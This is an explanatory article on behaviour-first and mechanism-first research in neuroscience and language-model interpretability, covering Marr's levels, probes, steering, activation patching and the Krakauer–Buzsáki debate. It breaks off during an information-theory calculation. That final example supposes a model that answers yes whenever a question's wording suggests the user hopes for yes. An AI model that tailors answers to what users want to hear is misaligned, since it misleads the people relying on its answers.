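# Behaviour-first and mechanism-first research in neuroscience and AI interpretability

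## Behaviour, mechanism and Marr's three levels

Behaviour-first and mechanism-first research are two approaches to explaining how a complicated system, such as a brain or an artificial neural network, produces its behaviour. Supporters of the behaviour-first view hold that researchers should normally describe what the system does carefully before studying its internal parts, and use that description to guide the study. Supporters of the mechanism-first view would start with the internal structure and take their categories from what they find there. The disagreement is an old one in neuroscience and has since spread to artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers try to explain large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers know how these models are trained on text, but they don't know in any detail what the models learn from it.

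Language models are in one respect much easier to study than brains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that anyone with a copy of a model can read its internal states and intervene on them. But many companies keep their leading models private, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that outsiders can then often study only the models' behaviour.

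### What counts as behaviour, and what counts as a mechanism

Biologists have no agreed definition of behaviour. *Plant Studies May Lead Us to Rethink the Concept of Behavior* reports that Levitis and colleagues collected about 25 definitions from the biological literature. In 1955 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animals in their natural surroundings, defined behaviour as "the total movements made by the intact animal". In 2009 Levitis and colleagues proposed an updated definition, the internally coordinated responses of whole organisms to internal or external stimuli. This definition counts doing nothing as a response and excludes changes better understood as development.

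Both definitions are broad. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) argues for a narrower one. Animals respond to almost anything an experimenter does to them, but under this definition a response counts as a behaviour only once someone has shown that it matters in the animal's natural life. For example, rodents run from a hawk that dives towards them but ignore birds of similar size flying straight over, and this is a behaviour because it helps keep them alive. A reaction to an arbitrary laboratory signal may be only a stimulus response.

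The distinction has practical uses. Larval zebrafish turn both eyes inward towards their prey when they hunt, and researchers who watched free-swimming fish saw this eye movement only during hunting. An experimenter who fixes a fish in agar and shows it artificial prey on a screen can therefore use the eye movement to tell hunting from other reactions.

A language model has no habitat or evolutionary past, so the test of survival value does not apply to it. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) surveys behavioural studies, which treat a model as a black box that takes in text and outputs probabilities for the text that should follow. Given "the boy", for example, a model usually gives "eats" a higher probability than "eat". Behaviour here means a regularity like this in how a system responds to its inputs, described without reference to its internals, so one strange reply to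 one prompt does not count on its own.

A mechanism consists of the internal parts, operations and organisation that together produce a behaviour. This definition is close to that of the philosopher William Bechtel, whom Krakauer and colleagues quote, and to the one Barez and colleagues give for neural networks. Because all these definitions include what the mechanism produces, anyone who claims to have found a mechanism also makes a claim about a behaviour, however roughly described. Krakauer and colleagues build on this point when they argue that behavioural work should usually come first.

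### Three levels of explanation

Much of the dispute uses vocabulary that the computational neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. Marr held that fully understanding any information-processing system requires answers at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level, a researcher asks what problem the system solves and why. The cash register adds prices because addition fits what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order of the goods should make no difference. Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. Multiplying the prices would also ignore the order of the goods, but one free item would make the whole basket free.

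The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that solve the problem. A cash register might store prices as decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when the sum passes nine. It could instead use binary numbers, which require different steps but give the same totals. The implementational level describes how the steps are physically carried out. Gears, transistors or a child with a pencil could all carry out the same decimal routine.

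Suppose a language model receives the text "Oksana Petrenko opened the meeting. An hour later the chair thanked Oksana". A capable model will give a high probability to "Petrenko" as the next word, copying the name from earlier in the text.

For the computational level, which concerns why a system does what it does, Ku and colleagues recommend starting from the training objective, because people chose it and wrote it down. Here the objective is to predict the next piece of text. Copying helps with this because writers repeat themselves. For example, a surname that followed "Oksana" once in a document will probably follow it again.

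At the algorithmic level, there are several candidates. The model might search for the previous "Oksana" and output whatever came after it, or it might output the most recent surname, whoever bore it. Both procedures give the same answer on the text above. But if someone called Liam Byrne enters the story between the two mentions of Oksana, the first procedure still outputs "Petrenko", while the second outputs "Byrne". An experimenter can run this test without examining the model's internals. At the implementational level, researchers look for the weights and activations that carry out the search. Weights are numbers set by training, and the network uses them to compute activations as it processes an input.

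Writers on this subject often equate behavioural study with the computational level. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who apply Marr's scheme to neural networks, label the top level "computation/behavior" and describe the cash register at that level only as performing addition. Till receipts would show that the machine adds, but not why a shop needs a machine that does. He and colleagues do recognise the missing part elsewhere, when they observe that interpretability studies seldom consider why a system solves the problems it solves. Behavioural experiments can also bear on a different level, as the test with Liam Byrne does, and Ku and colleagues place most such experiments at the algorithmic level.

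The "why" is useful because it yields predictions. McCoy and colleagues reasoned in 2024 that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency should not matter. They asked GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, to count the letters in a list. Ku and colleagues report that it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

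The objective for chat assistants is more complicated than this example suggests. After initial training on text, developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers. For example, an explanation of why an assistant declines a request has to account for that later training.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. Newer models change some components but mostly keep the overall design, which Chang and Bergen outline. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "preposterous" might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous". It then replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. These lists pass through a stack of layers, typically between ten and a hundred. After the last layer, the model turns the list at each position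 into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes a query for the current position and a key for every position it can draw on. The head gives a large weight to positions whose keys match the query well, then copies over a mix of information from the positions according to their weights. The feed-forward part, also known as the MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. Researchers often associate it with recalling facts.

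Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, so that at any position

activation after layer *n* = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all feed-forward outputs so far.

This is a slight simplification, since models also rescale the numbers between steps. But the sum makes transformers well suited to being studied part by part. A researcher can ask what one head contributed to it and what happens without that head.

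At the implementational level, a pair of heads copies the name. Barez and colleagues describe such a pair, which Elhage and colleagues identified in 2021 in a small model with two layers and no feed-forward parts. A head in the first layer adds to each position information about the token just before it, so the position of "Petrenko" contains information about "Oksana". When the model reaches the second "Oksana", a head in the next layer forms a query that matches this information, gives "Petrenko" a large weight and raises its probability. Larger models do this in more complicated ways, but the principle is the same.

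### Reading activations

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal computations by observing and intervening on them. Some of their standard tools, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, only read activations and by themselves establish only correlations. Ablation, steering and activation patching can support causal claims because they change activations.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. One could train a probe on the activations at the second "Oksana", and at similar places in many other texts, to tell whether the current name has appeared before. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information. Barez and colleagues stress that little else follows, because the later layers may never use it. A flexible enough probe can also learn the task itself from accidental patterns. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed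 in 2019 training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones.

A probe can find only what its designer thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders address this limit and the problem that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space along which some property varies. Training penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing the activation badly and for using many features at once. Researchers name each feature after looking at the texts on which it is most active. The name is a guess until someone has changed the feature and checked the effect on the output, and Barez and colleagues warn that many features may play no causal role.

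### Finding a direction by subtraction

Researchers who already know which property to look for can find a direction much more simply. They collect inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that texts in which the current name has appeared before give a mean activation of (3, 1), and texts in which it is new give (1, 1). The difference is

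(3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0).

The second number is the same in both means and cancels out. The direction for "seen before" therefore runs along the first axis.

To remove the direction from a particular activation, say *h* = (3, 4), one subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *v* = (2, 0). The size of that part is the dot product of *h* and *v* divided by the squared length of *v*, which is (3×2 + 4×0) / (2² + 0²) = 6/4 = 1.5. So

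(3, 4) − 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 4).

Removal sets the component along the direction to 0 and leaves the second number unchanged. New names had a mean of 1 on the first axis, so removal has pushed the activation past the typical value for a new name. For this reason, some researchers substitute an average value instead of zero.

The method cannot separate the intended difference between the two sets from an accidental one. If the texts with repeated names are also longer, the direction will mix repetition with length. The direction's quality depends on how well someone sorted the inputs, and that sorting is a behavioural description.

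### Changing activations

Ablation means removing or neutralising an internal component or direction, as in the example above, to see what changes. If the model stops copying names after the "seen before" direction is removed, that direction contributed to the copying. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer in another way.

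In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the same direction to the activations, for instance turning (3, 4) into (5, 4), or subtracts it, and observes whether the behaviour grows stronger or weaker. A consistent shift is evidence that the direction causally influences the behaviour. It does not explain the mechanism, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction found on one task or model may fail on another.

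Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher runs a model on two texts that differ only in the surname, Petrenko in one and Byrne in the other. The researcher then runs it again on the Petrenko text, but replaces the output of a single head with that head's output from the Byrne text. If the prediction moves towards "Byrne", the head carries information about which surname to copy. Researchers often express the effect as a fraction of the difference between the two original runs. If a score for preferring Byrne is −4 on the Petrenko text, 4 on the Byrne text and 2 in the patched run, the patch has moved the score 6 of the 8 points, or 75% of the way.

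With enough such experiments, a researcher can propose a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a task. The two heads that copy a name form a small circuit. The researcher must then test whether the circuit is necessary, by checking that disabling it damages the behaviour, and whether it is sufficient, by checking that the behaviour stays intact when the activity of everything outside the circuit is replaced. In practice, small circuits seldom pass both tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

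That percentage depends on the set of prompts. Researchers looking for the circuit behind a general ability usually define the ability by a dataset of examples, and judge the circuit successful if it recovers the model's performance on them. If they find a name-copying circuit using short English sentences about two people, their tests show that it works for sentences of that kind.

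## The dispute in neuroscience over whether behaviour comes first

By the 2010s, neuroscientists could intervene in animal brains with great precision. Using optogenetics, for example, they could switch chosen neurons on or off with light. They had also mapped every neuron and connection (the connectome) of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Krakauer and colleagues welcomed these tools but argued in 2017 that neuroscientists expected too much of them. Many papers combined several neural techniques with one hasty behavioural test, and the worm's behaviour remained hard to explain even with the complete map.

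### The argument for studying behaviour first

Krakauer and colleagues begin by observing that different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit can contribute to several behaviours. A researcher who finds certain neurons active while a mouse grooms can't tell from that alone what else the neurons do, or whether the mouse could groom without them. Artificial tasks add to the problem because they may produce patterns of activity that the animal never uses in nature. In an April 2026 podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 339*), Krakauer compared using such tasks to hammering in a nail with a phone, which is possible but reveals little about what phones are for.

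Research on motor learning illustrates the problem. In a typical experiment, a volunteer reaches for a target on a screen while the experimenter rotates the path of the cursor, and over many attempts the volunteer learns to compensate. Before he wrote about levels of explanation, Marr believed that researchers could work out how the brain learns from such errors by examining the circuitry of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Later researchers made progress on that circuitry, but behavioural experiments showed that people also learn from reward and use deliberate strategies at the same time, in a mixture that depends on their instructions and feedback. The combined result can look just like error correction by the cerebellum, so someone with a perfect account of the cerebellar circuit could have wrongly concluded that it explained all of the learning.

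Silencing neurons can show that they are necessary for a behaviour, and activating them can show that they are sufficient. Krakauer and colleagues accept such findings as causal knowledge but deny that they amount to understanding. As a test, they ask whether the findings would help anyone program a robot to do the same thing. Usually they would not, because the programmer needs the rules that the animal follows. In 1987, for example, Craig Reynolds reproduced the flocking of birds on a computer with a few simple rules. One of them, which dissecting a bird could not have revealed, told each bird to steer towards the average heading of its neighbours.

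Krakauer and colleagues also criticise neuroscientists' use of "filler verbs". A paper may show that silencing a circuit stops a behaviour, then add that the circuit "underlies", "mediates" or "regulates" the behaviour. They argue that the added sentence sounds like an explanation but only repeats the causal result. The criticism is fair, but it does not favour studying either behaviour or mechanism first, because a psychologist who writes that a skill "involves attention" has not explained the skill either.

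Krakauer and colleagues argue that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some behaviour, and that most behaviours have several components. In the 2026 interview, Krakauer gave the example of a running animal, which is also breathing hard while its heart beats faster. Neurons that are active during running might relate to any of these, so the researcher should decide beforehand which part of the behaviour to explain. Krakauer and colleagues therefore hold that, when the aim is to explain a behaviour, behavioural research is "for the most part, epistemologically prior", meaning that researchers generally need its results before they can interpret neural ones.

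Critics sometimes overlook the claim's limits. It does not apply to research on the biophysics of a receptor, for example, which has value apart from any behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues call for pluralism, in which the field supports several kinds of research at once, and expect findings about neurons to feed back into theories of the algorithm.

The reasoning also does not establish that behavioural work has to come first. If circuits and behaviours do not match one to one, and interventions alone do not explain behaviour, then neural data are not enough by themselves. But a researcher could still record from neurons, notice something odd and study the behaviour afterwards. Krakauer and colleagues support their claim about order mostly with examples of successful research, the most detailed of which is the barn owl.

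### How owls and gerbils locate a sound

A barn owl can locate a sound in complete darkness. One available cue is timing, because a sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right ear.

The differences are tiny. Suppose that an animal's ears are 6.8 centimetres apart and that sound travels at 340 metres per second. A sound from directly to the left reaches the left ear first by

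0.068 / 340 = 0.0002 seconds, or 200 microseconds.

For a sound 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead, the extra distance to the right ear is half as long, because sin 30° = 0.5. The difference is then 100 microseconds. (This ignores the curve of the head.)

In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a nervous system could turn such differences into directions. In his model, signals take time to travel along nerve fibres called delay lines, and neurons called coincidence detectors respond most when signals from both ears arrive together.

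Imagine five detectors in a row, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. The signal from the left ear enters at detector 0 and takes 50 microseconds to travel from each detector to the next. The signal from the right ear enters at detector 4 and travels the other way at the same speed. If the sound reaches the left ear *d* microseconds early, the two signals reach detector *k* at these times:

left signal: 50*k*

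right signal: *d* + 50(4 − *k*)

The times are equal when *k* = 2 + *d*/100. A sound from straight ahead (*d* = 0) therefore activates detector 2, in the middle. A sound 30 degrees to the left (*d* = 100) activates detector 3, which both signals reach after 150 microseconds, and a sound from directly to the left activates detector 4. The position of the active detector indicates the direction of the sound.

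The model let anatomists and physiologists look specifically for fibres of graded length leading to neurons that detect coincidences. Over the following decades they found much of this arrangement in barn owls. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that staining and recording, however extensive, would have led to such a complete explanation if no one had first analysed the problem and proposed an algorithm.

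The owl research is good evidence that a theory can guide the study of circuits. It is weaker evidence that behavioural experiments should come first, because Jeffress's theory was already partly about nerve fibres. He was guessing at a mechanism for a particular ability.

Gerbils face the same problem, but Krakauer and colleagues report, citing a 2003 review by Benedikt Grothe, that the mammalian auditory system solves it with a different algorithm and a different circuit. In one influential account, the balance of activity between the two sides of the gerbil's brainstem indicates a sound's direction, and there is no row of detectors that each stand for one direction. Many of the gerbil's neurons respond best to time differences longer than its small head can produce. As a sound moves to the left, activity rises on the right side of the brainstem and falls on the left.

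Krakauer and colleagues present the gerbil as further support because it shows that two circuits can solve one problem. They doubt that anyone could have worked out either mechanism without explicit hypotheses about the algorithm. But measurements of neurons established which algorithm gerbils use. Analysing the problem could not have revealed this, because the problem is the same for both animals. In 2026, Krakauer similarly described neural data as a way to break the tie between candidate algorithms.

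### Slow movement, electric fish and mirror neurons

People with Parkinson's disease move slowly, a symptom called bradykinesia. Doctors have long known that the disease kills cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger, and that drugs which raise dopamine partly restore speed for a time. This identifies a cause but doesn't explain why a lack of dopamine makes people slow. One possibility was that patients slow down to stay accurate. In 2007 Mazzoni, Hristova and Krakauer tested this with reaching movements and concluded that patients could move faster without losing accuracy, but had less implicit motivation to spend the effort. In 2015 Panigrahi and colleagues ran similar experiments on mice. They found cells in the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, whose activity tracked how vigorously the mice moved. Suppressing those cells made the mice move less vigorously.

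Krakauer and colleagues offer this as a case in which behavioural work came first, and it did come before the mouse experiments. But the discovery about dopamine preceded both. The behavioural experiment then explained what the loss of dopamine did to patients, and the mouse study located cells that matched the explanation. Krakauer called the example a little self-serving, because he ran the 2007 study.

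Weakly electric fish surround themselves with an electric field and find objects in the dark by sensing how they distort it. When two fish produce fields at the same frequency, each changes its own frequency so that they don't jam each other. Watanabe and Takeda demonstrated this in 1963 by recording a fish's signal, shifting its frequency slightly and playing it back into the tank. Because the behaviour could be controlled so closely, Walter Heiligenberg was later able to trace the circuit from the senses to the muscles in unusual detail. Even so, researchers overlooked a separate filtering system in the hindbrain for years because they tested fish with distortions that covered the whole body, which the fish treat as signals from other fish. Other researchers then tracked fish as they hunted and calculated that prey distorts only a small patch of the field. Experimenters found the filtering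 system when they imitated this smaller distortion.

This is probably their best example, because better observation of behaviour directly exposed a mechanism that existing experiments had hidden. Even so, Krakauer and colleagues mention that researchers may have first found the jamming response as a reaction to an artificial signal and recognised its natural purpose later.

Krakauer and colleagues use mirror neurons as a cautionary example. In 1992 di Pellegrino and colleagues reported neurons in the premotor cortex of monkeys that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Many researchers inferred that these neurons let the monkey understand the other's intention. The recordings were sound, but Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments included no separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything. They argue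 that the inference assigns to single cells an ability that only a whole animal could have, an error known as the mereological fallacy. Tests of patients' ability to understand actions have not supported the theory either, according to a 2009 review by Gregory Hickok.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

The methods of neuroscience are hard to judge on brains because no one knows the right answers. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried them on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip was used in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers, and a near-identical version ran the Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections of its 3,510 transistors, so it could be simulated exactly.

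Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each and recorded the state of every transistor. They knew what a good explanation would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and then fetches the next one. An instruction might, for example, add the numbers held in two small stores called registers.

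One method was ablation, which neuroscientists call lesioning. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by fixing it in the "on" position and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two games and 186 for only one. (These figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Each of the 186 helps with some basic operation, such as addition, that only one game happened to need at that point. No transistor is specialised for a game, though a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

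They also tried six other methods:

| Method | Result | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Relating each transistor's activity to screen brightness | A few transistors with strong preferences for certain brightness levels | The transistors shown do not directly control brightness |
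| Measuring correlations between transistors | Weak correlations in pairs but strong ones across large groups, as in brains | Very simple interactions gave rise to the pattern |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that differed from region to region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction |
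| Reducing all activity to six combined signals | Signals that tracked the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | They did not explain how the chip processes instructions |

None of these methods recovered the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. Several gave results that closely resembled published findings about brains, which is perhaps the most worrying part of the study.

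Krakauer and colleagues cite the study as evidence that recording and intervening do not produce understanding, but they object that ten seconds of a game with no player is hardly behaviour by their narrow definition. They add that recording a full game with a player would have helped little, because the researchers would still have had no hypothesis about what the chip was doing. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how objects in the game move, how players score and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip makes the game work that way.

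Jonas and Kording left the player out because their simulator was too slow for real play and no one had yet reconstructed the joystick hardware. They agree with part of the criticism. They write that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that they could have searched for circuits that add if they had known such circuits existed.

The engineer's approach has its own difficulty, because the 6502 is a general-purpose chip and the rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program. Close study of the game would reveal a great deal about that program but much less about the cycle of instructions, which is the same for every game. To find the cycle, researchers would probably have to run many small programs chosen for the purpose, which would be very different from the chip's everyday use. The study supports the claim that data and lesions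 are not enough, but it did not test whether starting with behaviour would have worked better.

### The case for starting with the brain

György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist at New York University, agrees that much research on brain and behaviour is poor but blames its psychological vocabulary. He wrote *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* in 2001, but a journal rejected it, and he published it nearly two decades later with the argument unchanged (Buzsáki, 2020). He argues that terms such as attention, emotion and will come from philosophy and everyday speech. People coined them long before anyone could examine a working brain, so there is little reason to expect each one to correspond to a distinct brain mechanism. Yet neuroscientists usually start with such a term and look for its location in the brain.

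Buzsáki's example is an imaginary study of greed. Researchers scan volunteers during a task meant to make them greedy and find three active areas. Other scientists may object that the task measured selfishness or meanness, and no measurement can settle the matter, because no one agreed beforehand what greed was. Buzsáki compares such studies to phrenology, the early nineteenth-century attempt to assign mental faculties to parts of the brain. He also complains about papers that report only the "involvement" of a brain area. Krakauer and colleagues make a very similar objection to filler verbs.

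A dispute from Buzsáki's own career is more persuasive. The theta rhythm is a regular wave of electrical activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation. Endre Grastyán, who studied cats, linked it to the orienting response, in which an animal turns its attention to something new. Cornelius Vanderwolf, who studied rats, linked it to voluntary movement. Buzsáki, who was Grastyán's student, tried to refute Vanderwolf by finding the rhythm in animals that were keeping still. Each time, critics replied that the animal was planning to move. Neither side could say how to detect a plan, so the experiments could not settle the dispute. After fifty years and hundreds of experiments, researchers still had no agreed term for the behaviour that accompanies theta.

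Buzsáki's remedy is to let brain activity help define the categories. He would record many neurons at once and predict the firing of one of them in two ways, first from the animal's behaviour and then from the activity of the other neurons. Suppose a rat's position predicts 50% of the variation in a cell's firing, while the neighbouring cells predict 80%. The difference of 30 percentage points measures what the label "position" leaves out, perhaps smells or past experience. A better description of the behaviour would reduce the difference, so researchers could compare two descriptions without first agreeing on what the words mean.

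In the Brain Inspired podcast debate *BI 084 György Buzsáki and David Poeppel* (2020), Buzsáki gave examples of how the vocabulary might change. Textbooks treat memory, planning and imagination in separate chapters, but studies of the hippocampus suggest that they share much of their machinery, so they might be one process. He also suggested that attention might be an internal version of what happens in the brain when an animal runs faster, since both appear to strengthen neural responses. Both ideas are still proposals, and the second in particular would need a lot of behavioural evidence.

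### Poeppel and Adolfi's reply

David Poeppel (one of Krakauer's co-authors) and Federico Adolfi answered Buzsáki in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* (2020). They accept that everyday words make poor scientific categories but deny that psychology still depends on them. Language researchers, for instance, now study units such as phonemes and syllables instead of looking for "language" in the brain. Evidence from many languages, from children and from patients with brain injuries supports these units, and other researchers have since found neural activity that corresponds to some of them. Poeppel and Adolfi see no reason to rank neural evidence above the evidence that first established the units.

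Poeppel and Adolfi also consider two starting points for research in the owl example. A researcher can start from the fact that owls locate sounds in the dark and ask what mechanism makes this possible. Or the researcher can start from the owl's nucleus laminaris, a cluster of cells in the brainstem whose input fibres vary systematically in length, and ask what this arrangement is for. The second question sounds reasonable only to someone who already suspects an answer. Poeppel and Adolfi argue that hardly anyone would have measured the fibres so carefully without some idea that timing matters for hearing.

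They find the same pattern in Buzsáki's own writing and call it the "implementation sandwich". A passage begins with a rough psychological idea, continues with a detailed account of neurons and ends with a more refined psychological idea. For example, Buzsáki first describes the physiology of sharp wave ripples, which are brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus, but when he explains what they do, he writes about searching the past and predicting possible futures.

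In a recorded question for the podcast debate, Krakauer put a similar challenge to Buzsáki. He quoted a sentence about how people imagine tools before making them, from Buzsáki's 2019 book, and asked him to rewrite it without psychological words. Instead of trying, Buzsáki replied that every experimenter starts with preconceived ideas and that he had never proposed to build up an account of the mind from neurons alone. He claimed that when psychological terms and brain mechanisms conflict, the mechanisms should take precedence.

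This reply brings the two sides much closer. Paul Cisek, another neuroscientist, asked in a recorded question why psychologists still used so many of the categories they had in 1800. Poeppel defended the progress psychologists had made in subdividing those categories, but he too made a concession, agreeing that neural findings might lead to a different list of the mind's parts and calling this an empirical question. In their article, Poeppel and Adolfi state that research starting from the brain can succeed, although they believe it never starts without background assumptions.

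The sandwich argument convincingly describes how neuroscientists work, but it does not fully support Krakauer and colleagues' position. They ask for careful behavioural work that breaks tasks down into components before neural work begins, which is much more than a vague idea that timing matters for hearing.

### Place cells

The discovery of place cells is the clearest case in these exchanges of a recording that came before the theory. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported recordings from single cells in the hippocampus of freely moving rats. As Buzsáki recounts, each cell fired mainly when the rat was in one part of the apparatus, and different cells preferred different parts. The firing did not depend on any particular sight or smell, and experimenters could remove almost any landmark without disrupting the pattern as long as some others remained. O'Keefe and Nadel built on these findings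 in 1978 with the theory that the hippocampus holds a map of space that does not depend on the animal's viewpoint. Their theory was a major departure from the prevailing view that brain activity is chiefly a response to the senses.

The researchers still had to watch where the rats went to interpret the firing. The psychologist Edward Tolman had already proposed the idea of a mental map in 1948 to explain how rats find their way through mazes. But no one had broken navigation down into components and then looked for a cell that responds to location. The recordings suggested a category that later research on behaviour and on neurons used.

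In *Calling Names*, an editorial on the exchange between Buzsáki and Poeppel, Bernard (2020) points out that the name "place cell" already contains a theory. Researchers have observed that certain cells fire when an animal is in certain locations, but the idea that the brain uses these cells to represent places is a hypothesis, and the name makes this easy to forget. Vocabulary that comes from brain recordings, such as Buzsáki's, can mislead too. Bernard notes that the waves physiologists call oscillations may not be oscillations in the strict sense, which requires a central value to swing around.

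### The argument in 2025 and 2026

In his 2026 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Krakauer again argued for establishing the goal of a behaviour first, then the algorithm, then the neurons, but he defended this order in more practical terms. He said that it is often easier to work out the algorithm from behaviour first, and that there are few good examples of researchers doing it the other way round. He described the connectome as a library that researchers can consult once they have a question, and doubted that staring at it would give them one. He considered a diagram of neurons a satisfying explanation of the knee-jerk reflex, but could not imagine one that would explain understanding the word "justice".

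*The ontological status of behaviour*, a historical study from July 2026, argues that science loses what it wants to explain when it subordinates behaviour to neural mechanisms. *Neuroscience of Behavior*, from October 2025, treats the two as complementary and holds that neither is sufficient alone.

The most direct recent challenge to this advice is *But What Behavior?* (Froemke, 2026), which questions how widely it applies. Froemke accepts that the four successes described by Krakauer and colleagues (sound localisation, Parkinson's disease, electric fish and motor learning) owed a great deal to theories of behaviour, but argues that most behaviours have no such theory for researchers to start from. Froemke also doubts that behaviour has to be natural to be informative. In a 1998 experiment, Hofman and colleagues fitted four adults with moulds that changed the shape of their outer ears.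 At first the volunteers could no longer judge how high up a sound came from, though they could still tell left from right. Over several weeks they relearned to judge height, and when the moulds were removed they could immediately do so with their normal ears. The brain can evidently store more than one map of sound location, which researchers learned by altering hearing artificially.

Froemke's other main example involves prairie voles, which form lasting pairs. Years of research had linked this to the hormone oxytocin. In 2023 Berendzen and colleagues bred voles without the oxytocin receptor and found that they still preferred their partners in a standard test. A follow-up by the same group found that the altered voles showed this preference after five days together but not after six hours, when normal voles already had it. Intervening on the mechanism had exposed a weakness in the behavioural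 test, which did not distinguish how quickly voles bond from whether they bond at all.

Most of what Krakauer and colleagues argued has held up. Neither Buzsáki nor Froemke claims that circuits and behaviours match one to one, or that showing that a part is necessary explains what it does, and Buzsáki shares Krakauer and colleagues' impatience with words like "involvement". Their claim that behavioural work should come first has held up less well. It is good advice when someone has a precise theory of the behaviour, as Jeffress did, and it would have spared neuroscientists much confusion over mirror neurons. But place cells show that a recording can also supply an idea that behavioural research lacked, and in the gerbil and the vole, work on the mechanism corrected a theory or a test from behavioural research.

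## How the argument was applied to language models

In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) argued for studying behaviour first in language models. They complained that AI researchers had many test scores showing how well models performed but few descriptions of what the models did, and they called for a catalogue of behaviours to guide the search for mechanisms.

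### The Newformer

The argument begins with an imaginary model, the Newformer. Suppose a company releases it tomorrow and it beats every transformer on nearly every test. Its design is completely different, with no attention heads. Its training data are public, but training costs so much that nobody can make a second copy, and smaller versions don't behave in the same way.

Many interpretability tools would fail on the Newformer because they depend on parts that only transformers have. Something similar happened when transformers replaced recurrent networks, which read text in order and update a running memory. Researchers had learned to visualise the gates that control this memory, but transformers have no such gates. Behavioural tests would still work on the Newformer. Researchers could check on the first day whether it repeats phrases more often than its training text does, or whether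 spelling mistakes make its output worse, as they did with earlier translation systems.

Holtzman and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are not enough. They give the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. If someone adds "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after an article, GPT-2 continues with a summary. People discovered this by reading the model's output, before anyone measured how well it summarised.

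Holtzman and colleagues say that behaviour has already guided mechanistic work in this way. In 2019 Al-Rfou and colleagues noticed that transformers copy from earlier text, and other researchers later found attention heads that do the copying. Holtzman and colleagues contrast this with studies of embeddings, in which several groups found that a model's embeddings tend to point in similar directions, treated this as a defect and tried to correct it. Later work suggested that the pattern may be harmless or even useful. The groups had measured a real pattern without knowing what it did for the model, though they might not have learned this from a catalogue of behaviours either.

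The Newformer example is a good argument that behavioural descriptions last longer than mechanistic ones. It is a weaker argument for studying behaviour first, because researchers can still learn about today's models with a tool that future designs will make obsolete.

### Measuring how much a behaviour explains

Holtzman and colleagues also propose a measure. They treat a behaviour as a rule that takes the input and predicts some aspect of the output, such as whether the model will get stuck repeating itself. The rule is worth as much as the information it gives about the output:

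I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B)

Here M is the model's output and B is the rule's prediction. H(M) is the entropy of the output, the uncertainty in bits before anyone applies the rule. H(M | B) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose that a model answers a set of questions with yes or no, half of them each way. Without a rule, the uncertainty is 1 bit per answer. A researcher then proposes that the model answers yes whenever the wording suggests that the user hopes for a yes. The rule proves right 90% of the time, both when the model answers yes and when it answers no. The remaining uncertainty is

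−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

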